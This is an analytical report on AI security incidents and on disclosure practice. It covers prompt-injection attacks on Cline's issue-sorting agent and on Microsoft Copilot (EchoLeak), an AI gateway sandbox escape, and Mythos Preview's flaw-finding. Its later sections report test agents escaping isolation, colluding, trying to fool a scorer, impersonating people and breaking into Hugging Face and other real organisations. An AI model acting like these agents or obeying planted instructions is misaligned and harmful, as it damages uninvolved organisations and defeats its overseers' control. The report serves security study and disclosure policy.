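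Many ransomware attackers don't wait for published exploit code. VulnCheck (2026) reports that 56.4 per cent of the flaws linked to ransomware in 2025 were discovered because attackers were already exploiting them as zero-days. Roughly a third still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. Code published later can't have started the zero-day attacks, though it may have helped more criminals carry out some of them.

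Researchers and criminals are both drawn to widely used products with serious flaws, so flaws with public code would be attacked more often than flaws without it, even if no criminal ever read the code. A fair test of the code's effect would have to compare flaws of similar severity in similarly popular products and establish that the code came before the attacks.

VulnCheck associates much of the recent growth in public exploit code with AI-generated programs, some of which don't help attackers because they are misleading or do not work. Systems such as exploit_agent can write an exploit from a software update, so withholding exploit code may delay attackers less than it once did. Whether researchers should publish the code also depends on what defenders gain from it.

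### What carries over to AI

These rates apply fairly well to conventional flaws in AI products. Of the 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities that Garrity counted, 28 (about 6 per cent) were in tools such as AI gateways, agents and systems for building models. VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on ten of them. Attackers who broke into Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, stole passwords and keys, installed cryptocurrency-mining software and tried to reach other machines, as intruders have done on ordinary servers for years.

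Flaws that AI discovers in ordinary software also seem to follow the usual pattern so far. Garrity found 1,061 published flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, of which attackers had used 14, or 1.3 per cent. He was especially sceptical of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 with a warning about what attackers could do with AI-discovered flaws. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from the project. Garrity traced 126 of them to published vulnerabilities and found that attackers had exploited one.

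These figures give only limited support to his conclusion that the danger has been overhyped relative to the evidence. One case in 126 is compatible with a true rate between 0.1 and 4.4 per cent, and many of the flaws are so new that attackers have had little time to use them. Attackers also can't learn from findings that nobody has published. The count may also be low because the project is working, if makers fix the flaws before anyone else discovers them.

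The comparison breaks down for weaknesses in a model's behaviour, such as its tendency to obey planted instructions:

- **There is often nothing to count.** A conventional flaw belongs to particular versions of a product and usually has an identifier. A thousand differently worded injections may exploit one weakness, and nobody can say how many "published flaws" that makes.
- **A fix is rarely complete.** A software update can remove a conventional flaw. Retraining may only make a model obey injections less often, so the attack can remain worthwhile for someone who can repeat it cheaply.
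- **The target changes without customers doing anything.** A company that hosts its own model can update it for everyone at once. Attackers then lose the slow, unpatched customers on whom they rely in ordinary software, but a later update could also bring the weakness back.

The delay between demonstration and attack may also depend more on what customers allow their agents to do than on attackers' skill.

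### LiteLLM: five days

LiteLLM is a widely used AI gateway, a program that passes a company's requests to different AI providers and holds the company's access keys. In 2026 it had a flaw in a feature that lets administrators test their own safety rules. The feature runs the administrator's code in a sandbox, but an attacker could escape it and take control of the gateway. X41 D-Sec had identified the flaw and made a proof of concept by 13 February, according to its *Security Advisory* (2026).

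According to Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* (2026), the flaw became public on 10 April and LiteLLM's developers released a fix on 15 April. The first probes reached Zenity's honeypots on the day of the fix, five days after disclosure and 61 days after the first working proof of concept. By 24 May, the honeypots had recorded 569 requests. Some only checked whether the feature would run code, while others contained complete attempts to escape the sandbox.

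Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* calls this "active exploitation" within five days, which is true only in a loose sense. The requests came from eight addresses, and those on 15 April were probes. GitLab's *CVE-2026-40217* (2026) adds that an attacker normally needs an administrator's credential to reach the vulnerable feature, and each of the 569 requests included a guess at one. The honeypots recorded real attempts to break in, but no theft from a real company. Zenity sells protection for AI systems and uses the honeypot data to build it.

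Vulners' *Exploit for Unprotected Alternate Channel in Litellm* (2026) lists a public GitHub exploit from 19 May, more than a month after the early probes began, so that code does not explain them. The attackers could have worked from the public description of the flaw, from the fix or from other code.

The EPSS forecast gave little warning. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-40217* (2026) shows a score of 0.19 per cent in April, 0.28 per cent from 12 May and 0.10 per cent from 22 May, while the requests were still arriving. One case does not show that EPSS is wrong, because attackers would be expected to exploit about two in every thousand flaws with a score of 0.19 per cent. But the fall in the score during the attack suggests that the forecast did not take account of the requests Zenity's honeypots recorded.

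Other evidence makes it more credible that attackers want what these gateways hold. Zenity recorded almost 3,000 attempts to steal the gateway's master key and its keys for AI providers through a different LiteLLM flaw. SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* reports, citing the security company Sysdig, that attackers used a third flaw to read sensitive database tables within days of its disclosure. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes sustained attacks on LiteLLM and similar tools, recorded by a separate set of honeypots.

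Stolen access to AI services is easy to sell. Techzine describes a marketplace that resells access to more than 30 AI providers without authorisation and accepts PayPal. Attackers find exposed services through Shodan and Censys, and start trying to exploit them within hours of their appearing there. Finding targets takes little effort, and the techniques are familiar. A new prompt injection against an unfamiliar agent seldom offers all of these advantages.

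### Cline: an attack before the disclosure

In December 2025, the developers of Cline, an AI coding tool, set up Anthropic's Claude to sort the problem reports, called issues, that users submit on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit an issue, and Claude could run commands while handling it. The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered that an instruction in an issue's title could take control of this process. The dates below come from Khan's *Clinejection* (2026), *Post-mortem* by Cline's Rizwan (2026), and *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an investigation by Zenity's Bargury (2026).

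| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline puts Claude in charge of sorting issues |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately, and Cline does not respond |
| 2 January | Khan tests injections in a public copy of the project |
| 28 January | An unknown person using the account "glthub-actions" submits an injection to the real project |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly builds fail in a way that suggests an intruder has tampered with them |
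| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings, and Cline removes the vulnerable process within 30 minutes |
| 17 February | Someone publishes an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool |

The source of the attack was very probably Khan's public tests. It cannot have been his article, which he published 12 days after the attack began. In the injection of 28 January, the attacker told Claude to install a package called "cline-agent-helper", a name Khan had used in his tests, and Khan confirmed to Bargury that the test copy had been public until recently. A security company had already described this type of mistake, so another researcher might have discovered the flaw independently, but is very unlikely to have chosen the same package name.

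The injection could make Claude run the attacker's code, but the sorting process had no access to the passwords, or tokens, that Cline used to publish new versions. However, it shared a store of temporary files with the process that built Cline's nightly release. An attacker could fill this store with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then put altered files in their place. The nightly build would load the altered files, exposing the publishing tokens to the attacker.

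Two earlier developments had made this much easier, though the underlying techniques stayed the same. In November 2025, GitHub began deleting old files as soon as a project's store exceeded 10 gigabytes, instead of once every 24 hours. Khan had also published Cacheract, a free tool that automatically replaces the files, and he thinks the intruder may have used it.

Publication on 9 February prompted Cline to fix the flaw after more than five weeks of unanswered messages, but the fix was incomplete. Cline deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry from which users install its command-line tool, and left the exposed one active. The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to have working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked them all. The unauthorised version appeared six days later and stayed available for about eight hours. Particle.news'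 *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads.

The altered version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, and contained no malware. Bargury concludes that the intruder was probably a bug hunter, partly because the same account had just tested a project that invited such attempts. That is plausible, but a criminal could also have practised on that project. The Hacker News (2026) reported that it was unclear who was responsible and why, and quoted a researcher at the security company Endor Labs who considered the overall impact low.

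If Bargury is right, the intruder probably acted for recognition or a reward, and a calculation based only on stolen money would not have predicted the attack. A thief with the same token could have sent malware to everyone who installed that version.

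## What do demonstrations achieve before anyone attacks?

An intruder attacked Cline while its developers were ignoring a researcher's warnings. Microsoft also received a private warning, about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot now known as EchoLeak, and fixed it before any publicly known attack. Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs, answers questions using the emails, files and chats that a user can open.

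### EchoLeak, from discovery to repair

*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that researchers at the start-up Aim Security spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned. In January 2025 they found that an outsider could make it leak private information by emailing an employee a message with instructions for Copilot. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the employee did not have to open the email. If they later asked Copilot about a subject the email mentioned, Copilot could find the email, follow its instructions and send information to the attacker. Aim called this a "zero-click" attack, although the victim still had to use Copilot normally.

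The attacker could have obtained anything Copilot was handling at that moment. Aim Labs' summary, *EchoLeak*, lists the chat history, material Copilot had fetched from the organisation's files and messages, and details such as the user's name.

Aim reported the flaw privately to Microsoft's security team. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found more problems in May, and then repaired the service on its own servers. On 11 June it published a notice in which it rated the flaw "critical" and told customers they did not need to do anything. Aim published its research the same day. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was a very long time for such a repair, and that it took so long partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them.

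### What "no customers were affected" means

Microsoft thanked Aim for reporting the issue "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted". SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft's notice also said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Aim's summary also says that no customers were affected, but it cites Microsoft, so it is not independent confirmation.

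The statement is fairly strong evidence against a large campaign, because Microsoft runs Copilot, holds its records, and knew from January what to look for. But Microsoft did not publicly explain how it had searched, how far back its records went, or whether it would have recognised a variant of the attack. Customers could not easily check, because the attacker could tell Copilot not to mention the email. It is therefore safer to conclude that Microsoft found no affected customers than that there were none.

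Repairing the flaw described in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) removed the opportunity to use it. Reddy and Gujral conclude that the private report and repair "prevented harm", but that is true only if somebody would otherwise have used the flaw, and nobody knows whether anyone would have.

CISA's assessment can also mislead readers about how much an attacker could learn. GCVE (2025), a public database of vulnerabilities, shows that CISA set the flaw's exploitation value to "None" on 14 June 2025. The value was still "None" in November 2026. It matches Microsoft's account of attacks, but it also means that no proof of concept is public. That is wrong, because Aim had published its method three days before CISA set the value, and CVEfeed's *CVE-2025-32711* now lists six public proofs of concept.

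### Why AI flaws fit the repair process badly

Coordinated disclosure works best when a flaw is confined to one product and its maker can fix it with an update. That was true of EchoLeak's immediate flaw but not of its underlying cause. Gruss says the cause is that the AI agent is designed to handle trusted and untrusted text together, and that a lasting fix would require a redesign.

Copilot's history supports him. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw, discovered in February 2024, that let a malicious email make Copilot gather private data and put it in a link. Microsoft fixed it in July 2024, and less than a year later Aim found a version that did not require the victim to click. Other products had the same weakness. In June 2025 researchers reported ShadowLeak, which used an email to make ChatGPT's research agent send out data from a Gmail inbox. OpenAI fixed it in early August,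 according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which found no evidence of a campaign against victims.

When several companies' products share a weakness, researchers also have to decide whom to tell. Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft and waited until Microsoft had finished fixing it before publishing. Aim hoped that other companies would then "wake up". Those companies learned the details at the same time as any attacker who read Aim's post.

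Public records of software flaws are designed for products with stable versions. EchoLeak's record has only a dash where the affected version should be, because Microsoft hosts Copilot and changes it for everyone. If an attack on such a service no longer works, a researcher can't easily tell whether the company fixed the flaw, added a filter for that particular wording or replaced the model. The attack could also start working again after a later update, so a company needs to keep the demonstration and repeat it on each new version.

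Standard vulnerability scores also fit such flaws poorly. On 16 November 2026 the Exploit Prediction Scoring System gave EchoLeak a 7.2 per cent chance of exploitation within 30 days, higher than about 94 per cent of known flaws, even though Microsoft had fixed it for every customer some 18 months earlier. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both assumed that an attacker could steal confidential data without a password, but Microsoft also counted effects beyond Copilot itself and a limited ability to alter data.

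A company that fixes a flaw on its own servers has less practical reason to publish a notice, since customers have nothing to install. Microsoft did publish one for EchoLeak, and a similar one, *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, for a later flaw. An AI company could instead pay a researcher for a report, fix the problem and tell nobody. Outsiders would see neither the payment nor the flaw, so it is hard to establish how often that happens.

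### Testing defences

Demonstrations can be useful even when there is no single flaw to fix. Defenders can use them to write detection rules, which specify the suspicious behaviour that security software should look for. Splunk, which makes software for searching security records, groups six such rules in its *Analytics Story* on PromptLock, the New York University prototype. Four flag programs or scripts in temporary or unusual folders, and two flag suspicious use of curl, a common tool for transferring data.

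Judging by their names, none of the six rules looks for a program that queries a language model. That may be sensible, because the model can write a different script each time, but each script still has to copy files out. Rules this general would also catch plenty of ordinary malware, so PromptLock probably contributed a test case more than a new idea. A company can run PromptLock on an isolated machine to see whether its alarms go off, but it can't learn from this how many real attacks the rules would catch. Splunk calls PromptLock a proof of concept but does not mention that a university built it, which anyone who finds it on a company machine would want to know.

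A demonstration can also correct false confidence in a defence. Aim got past three of Microsoft's protections for Copilot: a filter to detect injected instructions, a safeguard that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a restriction on which sites a page could contact. In July 2026 the security company Manifold found a similar gap in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that the assistant waited for a user's click before it started certain tasks but did not check that the click was real. Another browser extension could fake the click and make the assistant read the user's email.

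One successful bypass shows that a defence can fail, but not how often. A filter that stops 99 per cent of clumsy injections is still worth having, as long as nobody relies on it alone. Researchers' claims about their own products call for the same caution. Aim says in its summary that its product could protect "all AI agents" from this type of attack, but gives no supporting test results.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the decision not to release it

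A demonstration's result can also determine whether a company releases a product or a customer buys it. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it offered the model through *Project Glasswing* (2026) to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic claimed that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

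*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic was most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. In one test, the company gave its models flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, had already fixed. Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times, while the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts.

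Outsiders could check only a little of this in April. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described a few flaws in detail, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. They withheld almost everything else because more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unfixed, and they acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

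To compensate, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of some of the secret reports. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and nobody can feasibly write a different document that produces the same code. Anthropic promised to publish each report within 135 days of telling the software's maker about the flaw. Readers can then confirm that Anthropic already had the report in April. The hashes do not show whether a flaw is serious, or how many false alarms the model raised for each real discovery.

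This was the main complaint in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie on Schneier on Security. They thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly but had shown the public a "highlight reel". They also pointed out that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller, public models. Aisle's result weakens the claim that only Mythos Preview could do this, but finding a flaw is easier for someone who already knows roughly where it is.

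Other experts were divided. The developer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary. Peter Swire, a professor at Georgia Tech, said in Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* that many of his colleagues considered the model "pretty much more of the same". Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's NCSC, called it a big deal but unlikely to be the end of the world, and observed that organisations rarely lose money by predicting calamity.

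### What the later figures settled

In May, Anthropic partly answered the question about false alarms by publishing figures on the model's findings. There were 23,019 in more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. Anthropic reported that 1,587 (90.6 per cent) of the assessed findings were real and 1,094 (62.4 per cent) were confirmed as high or critical.

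In May, roughly one in ten of the reports that the model rated as serious was a false alarm, and more than a third were either false or less serious than the model had estimated. These figures imply that about 69 per cent of the real flaws belonged in the top two severity categories. In April, Anthropic's contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 reports. The two measures are not identical, but the comparison suggests that the April sample overstated the accuracy of the model's severity ratings.

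Anthropic multiplied 6,202 by the 62.4 per cent and predicted nearly 3,900 confirmed high or critical flaws. This assumes the unreviewed reports will be confirmed at the same rate as the reviewed ones. Carlini and colleagues had described sending the most severe findings to reviewers first, so the rate for the rest may be lower. Individual projects can also differ greatly from the average. For the data-transfer tool curl, one of five reported findings was confirmed as a vulnerability, according to VulnCheck.

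Repairs were far slower than discoveries. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 fixes, according to the company's own count, quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of fixes strange and objected that Anthropic was still asking the public to trust it. By November the total had reached 37,966 findings, with 217 marked as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck also counted 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, two of which attackers had exploited.

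In May the 97 fixes were 0.4 per cent of everything the model had found but 6 per cent of what Anthropic had reported to the projects, and developers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the public count also leaves out companies' repairs to their own products. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities*, Mozilla alone reported 271 fixes in Firefox. That is more than the whole open-source total in November.

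The evidence was good enough to justify a temporary restriction. If Anthropic was right, an immediate release would have given attackers a powerful tool while thousands of flaws remained open, and if it had exaggerated, the main harm was a delay for other people. The evidence was much weaker that the restriction would keep such abilities from attackers for long, given what Aisle did with public models. In October 2026 Anthropic began offering security professionals who pass its checks three levels of access, including access to a newer Mythos model.

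Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, traces EchoLeak to a combination he had seen in a dozen products: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can write, and a way to send information out. Organisations choosing an AI assistant can ask whether a product has all three and which one can be turned off.

### Should researchers publish the details?

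The case against publication is that it teaches attackers and can create unwarranted alarm. The first danger is real, since the intruder at Cline very probably learned from a researcher's public tests. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), a post from Aim, explains the complete attack, including how to make it more reliable. Microsoft had already fixed Copilot for everyone by then, so the post was of little use against Copilot, but it could have helped someone attack a similar product from another company.

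Alarm is harder to measure. Gruss told Goldman that he would be "terrified" if he were introducing AI agents at a company, and that every large company he knew was terrified too. Aim sells protection for such agents, so it profits from that fear. But the flaw recurred in several products, which suggests that the underlying concern was sound, even though nobody had found a victim.

Supporters of publication argue that attackers find flaws anyway. This is often true of ordinary software, where attackers are already using many flaws by the time anyone publishes them. It is less certain for EchoLeak, which took specialists three months to find. Supporters also argue that users can't protect themselves from a danger they don't know about, but that depends on whether users could act on the information.

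A simple calculation shows how much that matters. Let *r* be the chance that an attacker harms a given customer before the fix if the researcher stays silent, *k* the factor by which early publication raises that chance, and *f* the share of customers who protect themselves after reading about the flaw. Early publication reduces the expected number of victims only if

(1 − *f*) × *k* × *r* < *r*, or *f* > 1 − 1/*k*

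If publication triples the risk to unprotected customers, more than two thirds of customers would have to protect themselves for the overall risk to fall. If it raises that risk by only a tenth, because attackers already know about the flaw, about 9 per cent would be enough.

Aim's publications give conflicting accounts of what *f* could have been for EchoLeak. Its summary says organisations could set Copilot to ignore emails from outside, in which case some customers went months without a warning they could have used. Ravia says that, to Aim's knowledge, no setting could have prevented the attack. If so, customers could have protected themselves only by giving up Copilot, and early publication would mostly have helped attackers.

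Researchers also have choices between silence and full publication:

- **Delay.** Researchers usually keep a new flaw secret for 90 days or until there is a fix, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) notes. Aim waited more than four months. A deadline puts pressure on a slow company, as publication did on Cline. But customers remain exposed, without knowing it, until the deadline passes.
- **Partial detail.** Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library in billions of devices, that could let a criminal impersonate a bank's website. In May, Anthropic described the danger but withheld the technical details, although a fix was already available. That gives device makers time to install it. The protection is limited, because a fix gives attackers "a complete blueprint", as Jim Reavis, head of the Cloud Security Alliance, told TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing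 exposes 10K flaws*.
- **Sharing with defenders first.** Project Glasswing gave makers of widely used software a head start. Schneier and Lie objected that one company was choosing whom to protect, and that about 50 organisations lacked the expertise to examine medical devices, industrial controls or the software of regional banks. A head start also helps only those with enough staff to make the repairs.

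When the maker has fixed a flaw on its own servers, there is a strong case for publishing the full details, because other researchers can check the claim and attackers gain little against that product. If other companies' products probably share the flaw, the researcher should warn those companies privately first. If customers have to install the fix themselves, a short delay before releasing working code is reasonable, but a long one mainly keeps defenders uninformed.

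### When a demonstration is worth doing

A demonstration is most likely to be worth the effort and risk if it provides new information, uses a realistic target and reaches someone who can act on the result.

| Demonstration | New information | Target | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | One email could make a major assistant leak data without a click | A product in everyday use | Microsoft, which fixed it |
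| The PromptLock prototype | A language model could run a whole ransomware attack for less than a dollar | The researchers' own test systems | Makers of detection tools |
| Mythos Preview's open-source findings | Thousands of flaws that the software's developers had not known about | Current software | Volunteer and professional developers, who had more reports than they could quickly handle |

A demonstration can provide new information without using a new technique. EchoLeak resembled earlier attacks, but it showed that such attacks could work without a click and get past several of Microsoft's protections. The maker of an old model would learn almost nothing from another demonstration that the model obeys hidden text.

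The third condition is the easiest to neglect. Another report from Mythos Preview is less useful if developers are still working through the previous hundred, so checking reports carefully or proposing a fix may do more good than finding another flaw. The value of a test also depends on who runs it. Gibney's takeover of an unprotected email summariser revealed little about well-defended products, but a company about to release a similar summariser would have good reason to repeat the test, because it could still add safeguards.

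## Is it still a laboratory result when a test reaches real systems?

PromptLock was a university prototype with no victims, although it looked like a criminal's work. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered an intrusion into its live systems. This attack had also started in a laboratory, where OpenAI was testing the AI agents that broke in.

Several other tests reached outside organisations' systems that year. These events do not fit the usual categories of laboratory demonstration and attack in the wild, because the affected organisations had not given permission and nobody running the tests had chosen to attack them.

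### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities. For the test, OpenAI had turned off the classifiers it uses to block hacking in its public products. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with each other, but they gained both.

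Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's site. They took full control of at least one machine, copied passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also misused a customer's account at a company that OpenAI does not name, and a customer's application on the cloud service Modal.

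SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes two public repositories where the agents stored tools and stolen files, many of them largely intact. Investigators retrieved 510 items, and anyone else who found the repositories could have done the same.

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts had said they wanted the answers to the test. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test.

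The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says it accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators get.

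### Who noticed, and when

METR did not examine how OpenAI had handled the warnings, so the following dates rest on OpenAI's own account.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to ExploitGym but decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken over an internal service, and shut it down |
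| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reports an intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert about other activity leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts the company |
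| 21 July | OpenAI publicly acknowledges its agents' role |

When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible. Hugging Face had detected the attack and published a notice while OpenAI, which was running the agents, still thought it might be a victim too.

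OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly after making the connection on 20 July, but slowly if you count from May. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises the missed warnings. That criticism is fair, because OpenAI's staff found a serious compromise inside the company six days before the attack on Hugging Face and restarted the tests two days after finding it. But OpenAI itself published most of the evidence for this criticism.

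### Other organisations waited longer

OpenAI was slower to tell some of the others. It delayed telling the Australian government about an incident involving the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and later admitted its response was "not good enough". A delay like this matters even if the agents took nothing, because system owners routinely delete records and need to check them first.

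OpenAI has also acknowledged that its agents targeted the website of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector*. The company told reporters it was reviewing the most serious cases first and expected notifications to take months. That order is sensible, but OpenAI could send each organisation a short provisional warning before finishing a full investigation.

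Outsiders sometimes found the evidence first. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a test, and that volunteers then found more sites like it. Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) reports that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki many months before the public did.

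Such discoveries can also leave the source in doubt. According to 444.hu's *Egy AI-ágens most egy kanadai és egy amerikai kormányzati oldalt akart feltörni* (2026), the research company Transluce found that AI agents had tried and failed to break into a Canadian and a US government website. The methods resembled earlier activity attributed to OpenAI, but Transluce was not confident enough to link these attempts to OpenAI.

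### Anthropic, Irregular, Meta and Google

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 hacking tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found six runs in which Claude broke into the systems of three organisations, according to Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the disclosure to 30 July and the earliest test to April.

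Four of the six runs involved a company that the security firm Irregular had invented for an exercise, but a real company had the same name. Claude Opus 4.7 found the real company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 systems and broke into one company's application.

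Irregular had mistakenly left internet access available in some of its simulated networks. Models that it was testing for OpenAI and Meta also attacked real organisations. Google has acknowledged a similar incident, but much less is public about the Google and Meta cases than about Anthropic's.

Irregular published its own account on 14 August without saying how many tests had ended in an attack on a real system. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused the company of using ambiguous language that made several break-ins sound like one. Without a total, outsiders can't tell whether every case has been published.

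### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access while testing how well several models could solve hacking challenges with some of their safeguards turned off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Some agents invented human identities to deceive people. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), the attempts failed and the institute knows of no harm.

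The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, just after OpenAI publicly acknowledged its own incident. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, began an investigation within an hour and published its findings on 4 August. It also described its own part in the problem. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet.

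### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

In October, Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, tested how agents respond to an impossible task. It asked them to find the official answers to problems that did not exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them never to give up. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon with its built-in safeguards on.

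On 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch's real website for administrators' passwords and private test records. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that Epoch noticed the probing, then set up a decoy and a channel the agents could use to write to its staff. Within three hours it received 36,411 requests and 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch employees. Trajectory Labs discovered the activity when it read the agents' transcripts, and told Epoch the next morning.

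The two organisations agreed to continue on a copy of the website, but on 23 October agents reached the real site again. According to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*, Trajectory Labs suspended all its tests on 2 November and admitted that it should have asked Epoch's permission before the first one.

In its incident report, *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, Epoch AI says that the agents accessed no private data and that it could not independently verify which model was involved. A website owner can see the requests it receives but not the model behind them, so the claim that Gemini attempted the exploits depends on Trajectory Labs' records.

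### Consent, intent and target

The targets in these cases were real, and most of their owners had not agreed to a test. Epoch's case shows how consent can change the way such activity is classified. From 26 October, Epoch accepted further experiments knowing the agents could reach the internet, and it received more than 65,000 additional requests. That activity was heavier than on 20 October but, unlike the earlier probing, it counts as a test on a live product with permission.

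Intent is harder to classify. No one at OpenAI directed the agents towards Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped investigate the attack for Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But METR found that agents had joined the attack after recognising in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. In two of Anthropic's runs, Claude had reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. An instruction that clearly lists the permitted targets might prevent a mistake like Claude's, but is less likely to stop an agent that has already recognised that an attack is outside its task.

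Although no hostile person was involved, these events were not pure accidents, because people turned off the safeguards, wrote the impossible tasks and let tests continue after warnings. An expert quoted in Scientific American said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, replied in the same article that agents from several developers had repeatedly taken routes their operators had not authorised. Both points are compatible, since people created the conditions and the models behaved badly under them.

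The Hugging Face attack had the consequences of a "success with harm" on the ladder of evidence, but no threat actor was behind it. The most accurate description is a security incident caused by a test.

### Evidence that a simulation cannot provide

Unlike AISI's simulated networks, Hugging Face had real staff and monitoring, and its systems weren't built as targets. The agents still gained administrator-level access before the company contained them. This shows that such attacks can succeed against real systems, but one case doesn't show that most other companies would be breached.

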